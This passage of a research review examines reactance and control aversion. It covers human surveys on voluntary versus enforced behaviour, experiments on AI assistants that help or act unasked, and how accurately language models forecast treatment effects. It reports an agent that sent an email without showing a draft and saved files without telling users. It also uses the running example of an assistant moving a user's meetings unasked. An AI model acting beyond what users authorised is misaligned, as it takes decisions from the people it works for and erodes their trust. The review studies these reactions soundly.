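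Other experiments suggest that people accept defaults fairly easily. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) told participants about a default for climate contributions and how it might influence them. The default still worked, and they found no evidence that reactance changed the effect of this disclosure. Van Roekel, Giurge and colleagues tested three ways of getting healthcare employees to use email less, with 4,112 people in the survey part of the study. They concluded in *Nudges can be both autonomy-preserving and effective* that such methods can work while preserving people's sense of autonomy. However, one of the three was a "self-nudge" and none was a default, so the result is better evidence for mild influence in general than for changing someone's settings.

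People expect defaults to bother them more than these results suggest. Wachner, Adriaanse and de Ridder, in *And How Would That Make You Feel*, found that participants expected a default to violate their autonomy but did not expect this of messages describing what most people do. Participants were less negative in a follow-up with 750 people, which left out the explanation that most people are unaware of such influences. People asked to imagine a default have it pointed out to them, but people who live with one may never notice it. Their acceptance of defaults is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to changes they are bound to notice, such as a moved meeting.

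### The same behaviour, voluntary and enforced

In *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, Schmelz and Bowles (2026) asked people directly about things they were willing to do anyway. In April 2022 they surveyed a representative sample of 3,306 Germans about five ways of living with lower carbon emissions, such as eating less meat and not driving in city centres. Most of the sample also answered questions on five Covid measures. For each measure, respondents said how far they would agree with doing it if the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and how far they would agree if the government required it and checked that they did it. The questions were about respondents' own behaviour because a person can support a law without liking what it makes her do.

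The answer scale ran from 0 ("not agree at all") to 4 ("fully agree"). The answers about keeping the living room at no more than 21°C were as follows.

| Response | If voluntary | If enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fully agree (4) | 43% | 15% |
| Agree or fully agree (3 or 4) | 63% | 25% |
| Do not agree at all (0) | 11% | 43% |

Agreement fell from 63% to 25%, and the same people answered both questions, so at least 38% of respondents would limit their heating voluntarily but would not agree to a rule requiring it. They make up at least three-fifths of those who were willing to do it voluntarily. A preference model trained only on the voluntary answers would have predicted that most people would be content with the rule.

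Economists call this drop in agreement control aversion. It appeared for all ten measures but varied a good deal, and on average it was 52% larger for the climate measures than for the Covid ones. With enforcement, opposition ranged from about a fifth of respondents for masks to three-fifths for limits on meat. Respondents who described themselves as more altruistic agreed more with voluntary measures, and their agreement also fell more under enforcement. Schmelz and Bowles explain that control can only reduce a willingness to help that people already have.

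For all five climate measures, the best predictor of control aversion was the belief that the enforced version "restricts my freedom", which fits reactance well. But only a minority held that belief about each of the ten measures, from 25% for limits on short flights to 48% for limits on meat. Schmelz and Bowles suggest that the flight limits may have bothered people less because train connections are good. This fits Brehm's idea that losing an option matters more when there is no substitute.

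People may have objected to the enforced version simply because it was a worse deal. Someone who keeps her living room cool by choice can turn up the heating when she is ill, and no official checks her thermostat. She might oppose a rule because she wants to keep those exceptions, not because she minds who decides. The survey can't rule this out. Putting the two versions side by side may also have exaggerated the difference between them, and most of the climate rules people were asked about did not exist. In earlier waves of the survey, agreement with voluntary Covid measures accurately predicted how many people went on to get vaccinated or install a tracing app. That is good evidence that the voluntary answers were honest, but it doesn't test how people behave under a mandate. Schmelz and Bowles presume that most Germans would say they would comply with one, whatever they felt about it.

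### When people accept a rule

Depending on the measure, between 6% and 21% of respondents agreed more when the behaviour was enforced. One likely reason is that many people will contribute to a common goal only if they think others will too, and enforcement reassures them that others will. A change to one person's private calendar offers no such reassurance, so this reason for supporting enforcement would not apply.

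For most of the ten measures, people who thought the behaviour was effective were much less averse to having it enforced. Among people convinced that masks and travel limits worked, average agreement was higher with enforcement than without it. People with more trust in public institutions tended to agree more and, for some measures, to be less control-averse, but these effects were modest.

Schmelz and Bowles warn that the link with effectiveness may run the other way, with people doubting that a measure works because they dislike it. A keen driver who worries about the climate, for example, may find it comfortable to believe that banning cars from city centres would achieve nothing. Schmelz and Bowles also tested two ways of presenting the climate measures. They expected both to help, but neither had much effect on agreement or on control aversion. One stressed that people who failed to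 do their part would be punished, and the other presented a smaller carbon footprint as a shared moral duty.

For room temperature and meat, people who trusted institutions, worried about the climate and believed in the measure were about as control-averse as others. Schmelz and Bowles suspect that people treat intrusions on their bodies and homes differently, with feelings coming before any judgement of the benefits. If so, legitimacy reduces resistance much less in some areas of life than in others.

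### Whether opposition fades

Schmelz and Bowles see no evidence that mere exposure to climate mandates would make people mind them much less. They base this on four survey waves that followed respondents from early in the pandemic. Control aversion toward Covid measures was about as strong at the end as at the beginning, even though information, policies and the severity of the disease had all changed.

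They also cite rules on smoking and seat belts as successful mandates. Those rules changed what people do, but that doesn't show whether the people who first objected came to accept them or complied and went on resenting them. Following the same people from before a rule to several years after it would help distinguish these possibilities. The closest evidence here is the pandemic panel, which covers only about two years.

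A mandate can also have a lasting effect even if people continue to oppose it. Schmelz and Bowles show this in a mathematical model of a temporary ban on conventional cars in city centres. The ban makes electric cars less appealing as a way of doing good, because drivers resent the compulsion, but it also makes conventional cars less useful. If the loss of usefulness outweighs the resentment, more people buy electric cars. Chargers then become more common and the cars get cheaper to make, so still more people buy them. Once enough people have switched, the government can lift the ban and the change continues. If resentment is strong enough, however, sales never reach that point and the ban would have to be permanent. "Mandates can sometimes get you over a hump and tipping point," Bowles told Mother Jones (2026), though he added that they have drawbacks.

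Imposing a rule may also harm people's attitudes to things the rule never covered. Schmelz and Bowles argue that people who resented mask and vaccination mandates appear to have come to resent health workers too, and then governments and scientists in general. A researcher who measured only attitudes to masks would miss this. Similarly, if an AI assistant moved a user's meetings without asking, its developer might see her complaints stop but not learn that she had also stopped trusting it with her email.

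## Experiments in which an AI helps or decides unasked

People may respond differently to software than to a government or a partner in a game. When a program takes over, they might feel less insulted, because it has no opinion of them, or more annoyed, because they expect a tool to act only when told to. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) compared help from an AI with similar help from a colleague.

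In the first experiment, 761 full-time US workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking ChatGPT for ideas and hearing that it would be happy to help. Others imagined that a message from ChatGPT popped up as they worked, saying "Hey, let me help you with this." The remaining participants read matching versions in which the helper was a colleague called Taylor, writing over Microsoft Teams. Everyone then rated five statements, such as "This helper makes me question my competence", that measured self-threat, a challenge to someone's sense of being good at their job.

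ChatGPT's help scored 2.37 on self-threat when the worker had requested it and 2.70 when she had not. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two groups' answers overlapped heavily. Taylor's help scored 1.83 when requested and 2.83 when not, a gap three times as large. Unrequested help was about equally threatening from either source, but requested help was more threatening from ChatGPT. Harari and Amir suggest that the custom of returning favours makes a colleague's help easier to accept but doesn't extend to software. The experiment did not test that explanation directly.

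### Offering first and acting first

Harari and Amir's second experiment, with 571 US workers, compared offering help with delivering it without asking first. The helper was now PPointAI, a fictional PowerPoint add-on. In the offered version, it proposed to work on some ideas and ended with "Would you like me to proceed?" In the delivered version, it wrote "I took the liberty of helping you with this" and attached a draft presentation. In the requested version, the worker asked for help.

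| How the help came about | Self-threat | Willingness to accept the help |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Offered | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Delivered | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Offered help scored slightly worse than delivered help on both measures, though the difference in self-threat was too small to distinguish from chance. Harari and Amir had thought an offer might be less threatening than a finished draft, because it leaves the worker a decision.

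This suggests that an AI assistant may not avoid resistance by asking first. If the result holds more widely, the office worker might mind a pop-up proposing a new schedule for her week about as much as finding her meetings already moved, and the assistant could avoid bothering her only by waiting for her to ask. A developer also can't assume, as in the worked example of the two weeks, that an offer has no downside.

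Offered help was clearly more threatening than requested help, which is fairly good evidence that offering has a drawback. The evidence that offering is no better than delivering help unasked is weaker. Going by the reported test, the margin of error on that comparison is about ±0.27 points, so an offer could be less threatening than a delivered draft by up to 0.18 points, about half of the 0.37 points separating delivered from requested help.

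The scenario also made acting first unusually harmless. PPointAI attached a draft that the worker could ignore and left her own slides unchanged, whereas a calendar assistant that moves meetings changes the existing schedule. The offer also required the worker to upload her data, while the delivered draft was already finished, so convenience may have offset some of the annoyance. Participants only imagined the help, so they never had to spend time undoing it, which would take longer with a rearranged calendar than with a pop-up. Harari and Amir caution that the versions framed the help differently and that the effects may differ in size with real systems.

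### Threatened competence and threatened freedom

Self-threat is a threat to a person's sense of competence, whereas reactance is a response to threatened freedom. An unrequested offer can suggest to the office worker that she is managing her time badly, even if it leaves every decision to her. Acting should be more unpleasant than offering if she minds losing the decision, but about equally unpleasant if she minds only the suggestion. Harari and Amir's result is what we would expect from threatened competence, but it provides little evidence about reactance because they did not ask whether participants felt that their freedom was under threat.

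Threatened competence doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. In the second experiment, each extra point of self-threat went with 0.47 points less willingness to accept the help. Participants rated offered help 0.46 points more threatening than requested help, which would account for about 0.22 of the 0.50-point drop in willingness. Reactance, distrust or dislike of interruptions could explain some of the rest. The 0.22 may be too high, since participants who disliked the tool for some other reason may have rated it badly on everything.

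The results of an earlier experiment with 92 people are even more open to other explanations. In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024), participants imagined writing code with a program called CoCreator. In one version, they noticed they were slow and asked CoCreator to take over. In the other, CoCreator remarked on their slowness and offered to take over. Both versions required them to type YES before it could start. On a seven-point scale, loss of confidence in one's own competence averaged 3.45 when participants asked and 4.21 when CoCreator offered. Satisfaction averaged 4.23 and 3.14, respectively.

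The volunteering version also reduced people's intention to use CoCreator by 1.64 points. The reduction was still 1.41 points after Diebel and colleagues accounted for the loss of confidence, so that loss explained only about a seventh of it. The wording suggests another reason. Participants who asked for help said they would not review the code, while those who were offered help read "you will not be able to review the code I write". Those offered help could still refuse it, but the program had set a restriction that the others set for themselves. Reactance might explain some of the difference, and so might a sensible reluctance to share unchecked code.

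*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) found that, among 199 software developers, help the agent started was more threatening than help the developer started, but only when the agent was more competent than the developer. This fits threatened competence better than reactance, because someone who minds losing a decision has no obvious reason to mind it less when a worse programmer makes it. If the finding carries over to current agents, which often outperform their users, unrequested help may threaten people's confidence more often as the agents improve. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, a scenario experiment with 135 people, also found that self-threat made people less willing to accept unrequested help.

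### Freedom threats from chatbots and apps

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, measured reactance to advice, not to actions. Their 158 participants played characters who were about to break a resolution. One character, diagnosed with high blood pressure, had decided to eat less salt and fat but was now planning a large fast-food dinner. Participants told a chatbot about their character's plan, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote a reply in one of three styles. The direct style gave orders, such as "You should not use a hosepipe". The polite style suggested alternatives to consider. In the third style, called verbal leakage, the chatbot expressed disapproval as if by accident and then corrected itself, for example by calling a television "less necessary—I mean—a large TV purchase".

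| Style | Threat to freedom | Anger | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.75 | 2.45 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 2.00 | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Verbal leakage | 2.83 | 2.39 | 3.00 |

Direct orders from the chatbot provoked more anger than polite suggestions, even though it was recommending what the characters had already decided to do. The verbal leakage messages also used hesitant words such as "maybe", yet people found them as threatening as orders. Participants may have reacted to the judgement these messages implied, which a system that only checked for commands would miss. Some participants found the polite chatbot boring. Its messages also often gave a reason for the advice, which may have made them more persuasive regardless of tone.

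People also put up with reactance when they get something in return. Oh, Nah and Yang, in *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, surveyed 297 people about AI applications they already used. The more autonomous an application seemed, the more people felt it threatened their freedom and the more reactance they reported. But they also found autonomous applications more personalised, which cancelled out the harm that reactance did to their attitudes. A preference model trained on overall attitudes could therefore predict that autonomy makes no difference, when it has a good and a bad effect of similar size. If a developer then made an application more autonomous without making it more personalised, users would get only the bad effect.

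In the same survey, perceived threat rose more steeply with an application's autonomy among people who felt more in charge of their technology. This fits Brehm's condition that people must regard a decision as their own. However, the survey can't establish causation, because people who already resent an application may pay more attention to what it does by itself.

### Restrictions that people do not notice

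People cannot resist a restriction they don't notice, because reactance depends on perceiving a threat. For example, if a shopping app hides every shirt above a certain price, the shopper picks one of the shirts she can see and is content.

*Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* describes an online experiment based on this concern. Its 137 participants had to buy a T-shirt from a web shop while a budget app exerted one of five degrees of influence: none, a nudge, a restriction the shopper could reverse, a restriction she could not reverse, or a covert restriction. Participants answered questions right after shopping, and again after reading about how AI supports decisions and how it can become paternalistic, meaning that it restricts people for their own good. The study reports evidence of a "reactance deficit", in which people have difficulty summoning reactance even against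 highly paternalistic systems.

The theory predicts a weak reaction to the covert restriction. A weak reaction to an open restriction that nobody could reverse would be more surprising, but it need not mean that people's defences failed, because a T-shirt matters little and a budget app is meant to limit spending. With about 27 people in each version, the experiment could also have missed a moderate reaction. The second round of questions could instead have exaggerated the reaction, because a text about paternalism can lead people to think they are expected to complain.

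The idea matters for prediction even if this experiment is modest evidence for it. A model that forecasts whether the office worker will object to a change also has to forecast whether and when she will notice it. She might say nothing for a month, which would look just like approval in the records, and then object to all of the assistant's changes on the day she discovers them.

Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, asked 305 participants about 23 everyday situations in which an AI assistant takes some initiative. They broadly accepted mild steering but consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, even though they did not always see those actions as reducing their autonomy. So people may resist where they perceive no loss of freedom, which reactance in Brehm's sense can't explain, though distrust or fear of mistakes might. A developer who asked users only whether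 they still felt in control would underestimate how many would object.

### Offers from working software

Studies of people using real software measure actual reactions rather than imagined ones, but they are small and few compare modes of change. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional programmers over five working days. They added a feature called ProAIDE to the participants' code editor that suggested improvements to their code without being asked. The software recorded 229 offers of help and whether the programmer opened, closed or ignored each one.

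Programmers opened 52% of the suggestions ProAIDE made just after a commit, which saves a finished piece of work to the project's history, and 46% of those it made after an unclear instruction to the AI. They opened only 31% of the suggestions it made after they had rejected an edit by the AI, and actively closed 62%. One participant said these last suggestions felt like an advertisement.

Reactance could explain the last result, since the programmer had just made a decision and the software raised the subject again anyway. But she might also have rejected the edit because the AI had misunderstood her code, which would give her little reason to expect a better second attempt. Kuo and colleagues did not assign the timing at random, so the moments they compared also differ in other ways. The rates were stable over the five days, but the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8, and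 the people who minded most may have been the ones who stopped.

ProAIDE never changed any code until the programmer told it to. In an early version, the AI's chat panel opened by itself, and some of the seven programmers who tried it found this intrusive. Kuo and colleagues replaced the automatic opening with a small notice that asked first. This is some evidence that asking helps, but they did not compare the two versions directly.

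Software can offer help unasked without making people feel less in control. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) studied an AI that started conversations with people scrolling through a content feed. They felt about as much in control as people who had to start the chat themselves (the difference was not statistically detectable), and they rated the acceptability of the AI's initiative 5.61 out of 7. The AI waited until they had scrolled past about 20 items, then made observations such as "Your feed is 70% food" instead of telling them to diversify. It changed nothing until they clicked, and then replaced only 20–30% of items at a time. Harari and Amir's participants reacted worse to an offer, perhaps because they were imagining skilled work. An offer to help with scrolling is unlikely to threaten people's sense of competence, because few take pride in doing it well.

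The same person can also welcome one offer and resent another. One participant in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) liked the software's suggestions about phrasing, but said merely seeing its ideas for themes felt as if "my territory was invaded". Other writers welcomed ideas. The software did not account for which parts of the work each user wanted to keep to herself. A score for how much someone likes unrequested help in general would not have captured this participant's reaction.

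### An agent that acts without checking

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act by itself to read and write files, run commands and send email. The students used it for five tasks, including finding a payment deadline, comparing internships and writing to a professor, and rated it on five-point scales after each task.

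OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft. The students' wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for this task, compared with 2.85 or less for every other task. Trust was also lower, at 3.10, compared with at least 3.80 for the others. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that people regret what an agent did because they hadn't authorised it, rather than because the agent did it badly.

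But the students had told OpenClaw to send the email. One acknowledged this but still thought OpenClaw should have let a person review the message first, in case there was something to add or leave out. Someone who feels no reactance could want a preview for the same reason. The students also rated the email the least successful of the five tasks (3.70, against 4.30 or more for the others), so its quality may have contributed to their unease.

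Another task gives cleaner evidence about unrequested actions. The students asked for a two-day schedule, and OpenClaw also saved it as a file without telling them. Eight of the 20 expressed surprise at this, even though the schedule was useful and an extra file is easy to delete. The students' wish to be asked first was still low for this task, at 2.55. They seem to have cared more about being told what the agent had done than about being asked for permission.

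Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people most want to be asked when an action reaches someone else and can't be undone. Checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes, but the wish for approval was just 2.40 because the agent only identified the right file and left the submitting to the student. The researchers acknowledge that the study can't separate permanence from visibility to others. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order. The documents were invented and the email went to a test account, so the students would probably have been more cautious if the consequences had been real.

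These results are compatible with Harari and Amir's. A preview lets someone stop a mistake before it reaches her professor. That practical benefit was mostly absent from the PowerPoint scenario, because a draft in an attachment can't embarrass anyone. Asking can protect her control over what happens and still imply that she needs help, so whether it reduces resistance depends on which of these matters more in the task.

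None of the studies with working software randomly assigned people to an agent that asked first or one that acted unasked, and then recorded what they did about the same change. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) uses measures that would suit such an experiment. It records how often people working alongside an agent in a web browser take over, how much of the work they then do, when they step in and whether they hand control back. Taking over does not by itself show resistance, since the user may only be correcting an error. An experiment could have the agent make the same correct change for everyone, but at the request of some people, after offering it to others, and without asking the rest. Errors could not then explain a difference in how often the groups undid the change. Asking everyone afterwards to choose between the old and new versions would identify the people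 who had undone a change they preferred.

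## How well AI forecasts the results of experiments on people

A treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome, compared with a group that did not receive it. The downside of not being asked is also a treatment effect, and its comparison group is people who were offered the same change. An AI system would have to estimate this effect to predict that the office worker would spend ten minutes moving her meetings back. Researchers have tested AI on hundreds of other treatment effects, and some of the results are impressive.

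### Simulating 70 experiments

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. They tried to predict the effects with simulated users, which are language models prompted to respond as a particular person, or kind of person, would. The researchers gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, a description of an American and the text that one group of participants had read, then asked how such a person would answer the survey. They averaged the simulated answers in each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a predicted effect.

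GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 476 effects and reported a correlation of r = .85, so the predictions accounted for about 72% of the variation between effects. The correlation is far higher than the .20 between forceful wording and one reader's reactance, partly because GPT-4 was predicting averages over many people, in which individual differences mostly cancel out. Predicting how a single conversation will affect one person is a separate problem.

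GPT-4's training data may have included some of the experiments. But the correlation was still high for studies that had not been published or posted online by its training cutoff, so memorization can't explain most of its success.

Its predictions were also systematically too large, at about twice the real size according to the economist Steve Bickley, who wrote about the study. A correlation can't reveal this kind of error. If people's dislike of three changes measured 1, 2 and 3, forecasts of 2, 4 and 6 would correlate with it perfectly. A calendar assistant using those forecasts could correctly rank the changes by how much people mind them. But if the second change had a benefit of 3, people would on balance welcome it, while the assistant would predict objections because the forecast dislike was 4.

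Ashokkumar and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlation between its forecasts and the actual effects was lower than before, but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. Since the experts did no better, these effects may have been harder to predict. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that they make partly different mistakes.

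### Newer models and unpublished results

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested six models newer than GPT-4 on studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Without web access, each model read the plan that the researchers had registered in advance and forecast the effect directly, rather than by simulating participants.

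The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers first released in May 2026 or later. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its average error was 0.098. Always guessing the average effect in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082 and an average error of 0.122. Astra's advantage is clearer in the mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors and was 39% lower than for the simple guess.

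These models also seem to exaggerate much less than GPT-4 did. Vivalt fitted a line relating forecasts to results, where a slope of 1 would mean that the two rise by equal amounts. On the most recent papers, the slope was 0.86 for Astra and for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and 0.90 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Some of the improvement may come from asking the models for the effect directly instead of having them simulate participants, and the experiments also differed.

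Forecasts with an average error of about 0.1 standard deviations would be accurate enough to detect the effects of forceful wording (about 0.4) and of unrequested help from ChatGPT (about 0.25). But it isn't clear that forecasts about imposed changes would be as accurate. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast, and very large errors on a few papers strongly influenced the averages. Forecasts of an effect that surprises economists could have similarly large errors.

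The uncertainty in the models' forecasts was some guide to their errors. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83% of results, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. A developer could treat a wide range as a reason to run an experiment before making a change for everyone.

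### Predicting which life people would choose

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* is closer to what a preference model does, because it concerns which outcomes people want. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked 2,907 Americans to read pairs of life stories and answer "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The stories described work, family, friendships, income and the age and cause of death. The March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before anyone had published the human results.

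Two people who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first, so its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

That is less remarkable than it sounds, because people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they picked the same life only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that once this noise is removed, an average of 80% of people prefer the more popular life in a pair. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 picked the majority's favourite in an estimated 92% of pairs, though the margin of error is wide. By the same estimates, a model that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with a given person only about 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 is already close to that limit, and to exceed it, a model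 would have to predict which people are in the minority.

Abdel Haq and colleagues found that giving the model more information about each person did not meaningfully improve its predictions. They tried giving it people's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to such things as money, risk and work. Much richer information may work better. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users built from in-depth interviews with 1,000 people. The simulated users reproduced those people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later.

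The life stories also let the researchers measure how much of one good thing people would give up for another. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its answers implied giving up an amount of income for a longer life or an easier job that was within 50% of the human figure. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices better, but its trade-offs differed from the human ones by between 50% and 150%. The calendar case depends on a similar trade-off, between having a free morning and being asked first.

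The older models GPT-4.1 and o3 gave broadly similar results, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini did worse. This is good evidence that large models have learned a lot about what people value. But both lives in each pair were presented to the reader in the same way, so GPT-5.4 could have matched every choice without being able to predict how people respond to changes made without asking them.

### Why a good description can give the wrong effect

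A model can have good descriptive fit, meaning its predictions are close to what people in each situation say or do, and still get a treatment effect wrong. Suppose people rate a new calendar layout 70 out of 100 when someone offers it and 60 when someone imposes it, so the treatment effect is 10 points. A model that predicts 65 in both situations is off by only 5 points each time, but it predicts no effect.

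| | Offered | Imposed | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Model B | 66 | 64 | 2 |

Model A's predictions of the two ratings are both off by 10 points, but it gets the effect exactly right because the errors are in the same direction and cancel when one rating is subtracted from the other. Model B's predictions are each off by only 4 points, but it misses most of the effect because one is too high and the other too low. A developer who checked only how closely the models matched people's ratings would choose Model B.

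Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, found this problem when they used three language models to simulate a climate change experiment with 59,508 participants from 62 countries. Some participants did nothing, and the others each read or did one of 11 things intended to change their attitudes, such as writing a letter to a future generation. Li and Ji gave the models a profile of each participant, including education, possessions and political views, and the text of any intervention. The models then predicted the person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to do some work to have trees planted.

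With ordinary prompting, the models' predictions of belief were on average within one point of the real figure on a 100-point scale, but their predictions of the average treatment effects were off by 8.8 to 9.5 points, depending on the model. Linear regression, a simple statistical method, was off by 4.3 points when given the same kind of profiles.

The comparison gives regression an advantage because Li and Ji fitted it to the answers of other participants in each group, whereas the language models, under ordinary prompting, were given no participants' answers. The comparison shows that the task was not impossibly hard, but not that regression could have forecast an experiment nobody had run. The average country had only about 80 people in each group, so part of both error figures comes from chance variation in the measured effects.

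Having the models first infer a person's values, beliefs and sense of duty cut their errors in predicting effects by 34% to 41%, but almost all of the improvement was in belief and policy support. Giving the models the answers of six similar participants made them better at describing people's answers, but it raised the error of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in predicting effects on tree planting from 8.4 points to 44.2. A developer who tuned prompts only to match people's answers could have made the forecasts of change far worse.

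Only two of the ten countries that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini described best were also among the ten whose treatment effects it predicted best. There may be a similar mismatch for groups within a country. Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that simulated survey respondents were especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults. In Ashokkumar and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, GPT-4's predictions of effects were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. The studies addressed different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive. Smith's companion article, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups. An assistant that relied on them might wrongly assume that older users object to calendar changes much more than younger users do.

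### When models expect people to act on their attitudes

The models in Li and Ji's study did worst at predicting what people would do. Among the human participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with the amount of work done for trees (r = .11). In GPT-4o mini's simulations the correlation was .39, and it rose to .75 when the model was prompted to reason from people's values. The simulations also overstated how closely an intervention's effect on belief was related to its effect on action. The real effects were essentially uncorrelated (r = −.03), but the effects predicted with the reasoning prompt were strongly correlated (r = .82).

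Li and Ji suggest that the cause is the text that models learn from. When people write about what someone did, they usually give reasons that explain it, and they less often record the many times someone believed in a cause and did nothing. The researchers did not examine the models' internal workings, so this is a guess. They also told GPT-4o mini that actions usually change less, and more slowly, than attitudes. This slightly improved its forecasts for one of three interventions, barely changed them for another and worsened them for the third.

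This applies to the office worker, who prefers the new week but moves her meetings back. A model that infers behavior from preferences would predict that she keeps the new week. If also given the information that unrequested changes annoy her, it could make the opposite mistake and predict that she will undo all of them. But annoyed people may do nothing, so a model could correctly predict her preferences and her annoyance but not what she does.

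The evidence is indirect, since people may skip planting trees just because the work is dull. The models were also small and cheap. They were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, both released in 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, released in 2025. Li and Ji recommend repeating the test with larger or newer models. Vivalt's results suggest that such models would estimate the effects better, but her overall error figures don't separate attitudes from actions.

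GPT-4o mini's forecasts of belief and policy support were also most inflated for exercises that rely on what people imagine or feel, such as writing a letter as their future selves, and least inflated for messages about social norms. Li and Ji point out that a model can read an argument in the text, while an inner experience differs from person to person and is less often written down. Having meetings moved without being asked is also an experience, but people have written a good deal about resenting interference, which may give a model more to go on.

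### Errors in both directions

Developers can't correct AI forecasts by scaling them all by the same amount, because even a single model can overstate some effects and understate others. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used an archive of thousands of A/B tests of news headlines. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows users one of two versions of something and compares what they do. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini how often a typical user would click on each headline, and its raw predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect. The same model had overstated the effects of the climate interventions on belief and policy support.

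The researchers then tried to correct the predictions using past tests. A straight-line correction failed on tests they had held back, but more flexible methods matched the human effect to within sampling error. Such a correction assumes that the model's prediction captures everything about the change that affects people's response, and that predictions relate to responses in the new test as they did in the old ones.

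Imposed changes could easily violate both. Suppose a model gives the office worker's new week a score of 80 whether the assistant offers it or imposes it. A correction based only on the score and her background would produce the same number in both cases, however much data went into it. Even if the model gave imposed changes a lower score, a company that had only tested offers would have no data on how much lower the real response is. Spotify concludes that replacing users with a model is generally hardest to justify for new kinds of change, where it would save the most effort. Headlines, by contrast, are close to an ideal case because they are short and models are trained on vast numbers of them.

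Models can also predict an effect where people show none. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Cui and others that repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models in place of people. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But when an effect had not been statistically significant in people, the models produced a significant result up to 83% of the time. One possible reason is that simulated users vary less than real people, as Li and Ji also found. With less variation, even a small difference looks reliable.

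Neither Greenberg and Saxe nor Harari and Amir found that imposing help was clearly worse than offering it. But a model that had learned the general idea of reactance, that people hate interference, might predict clear resistance in both experiments.

### Models that show reactance themselves

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models' own answers for 30 cognitive biases, including reactance. They wrote two versions of each management problem, nearly identical except for an element that should provoke the bias, and compared the options a model chose. They found every one of the 30 biases in at least some of the models. Developers have since replaced most of those models with much more capable ones, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

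A model that makes a defiant choice when a problem mentions a restriction is displaying something like reactance, but that is little evidence that it can predict reactance in people. Predicting reactance means estimating how other people would respond. A calm negotiator can do that without feeling defiant, while someone who resents every instruction may be a poor judge of how much other people mind being told what to do.

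Simulated users predict how people will respond by answering as if they were those people, which makes the difference easy to overlook. If GPT-4 gives an angry answer in the role of the office worker, that answer is part of a forecast about her. The forecast's accuracy depends on how real office workers respond. Malberg and colleagues compared the models' answers across two versions of a problem, which can reveal a model's bias but can't measure how accurately it predicts people.

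### The missing test of imposed and chosen changes

No published study appears to have tested AI forecasts of how people react to the same change when they request it, are offered it or have it imposed on them. Two studies in Vivalt's collection come fairly close. One concerns school phone bans, and the other concerns restrictions on buying sugary drinks with SNAP benefits, the US government's help with food costs. Both estimate the effect of a restriction compared with no restriction, but neither compares people who had a limit imposed on them with people who chose the same limit. Even a perfect forecast of their results therefore wouldn't show whether a model can predict how not being asked affects people's reactions.

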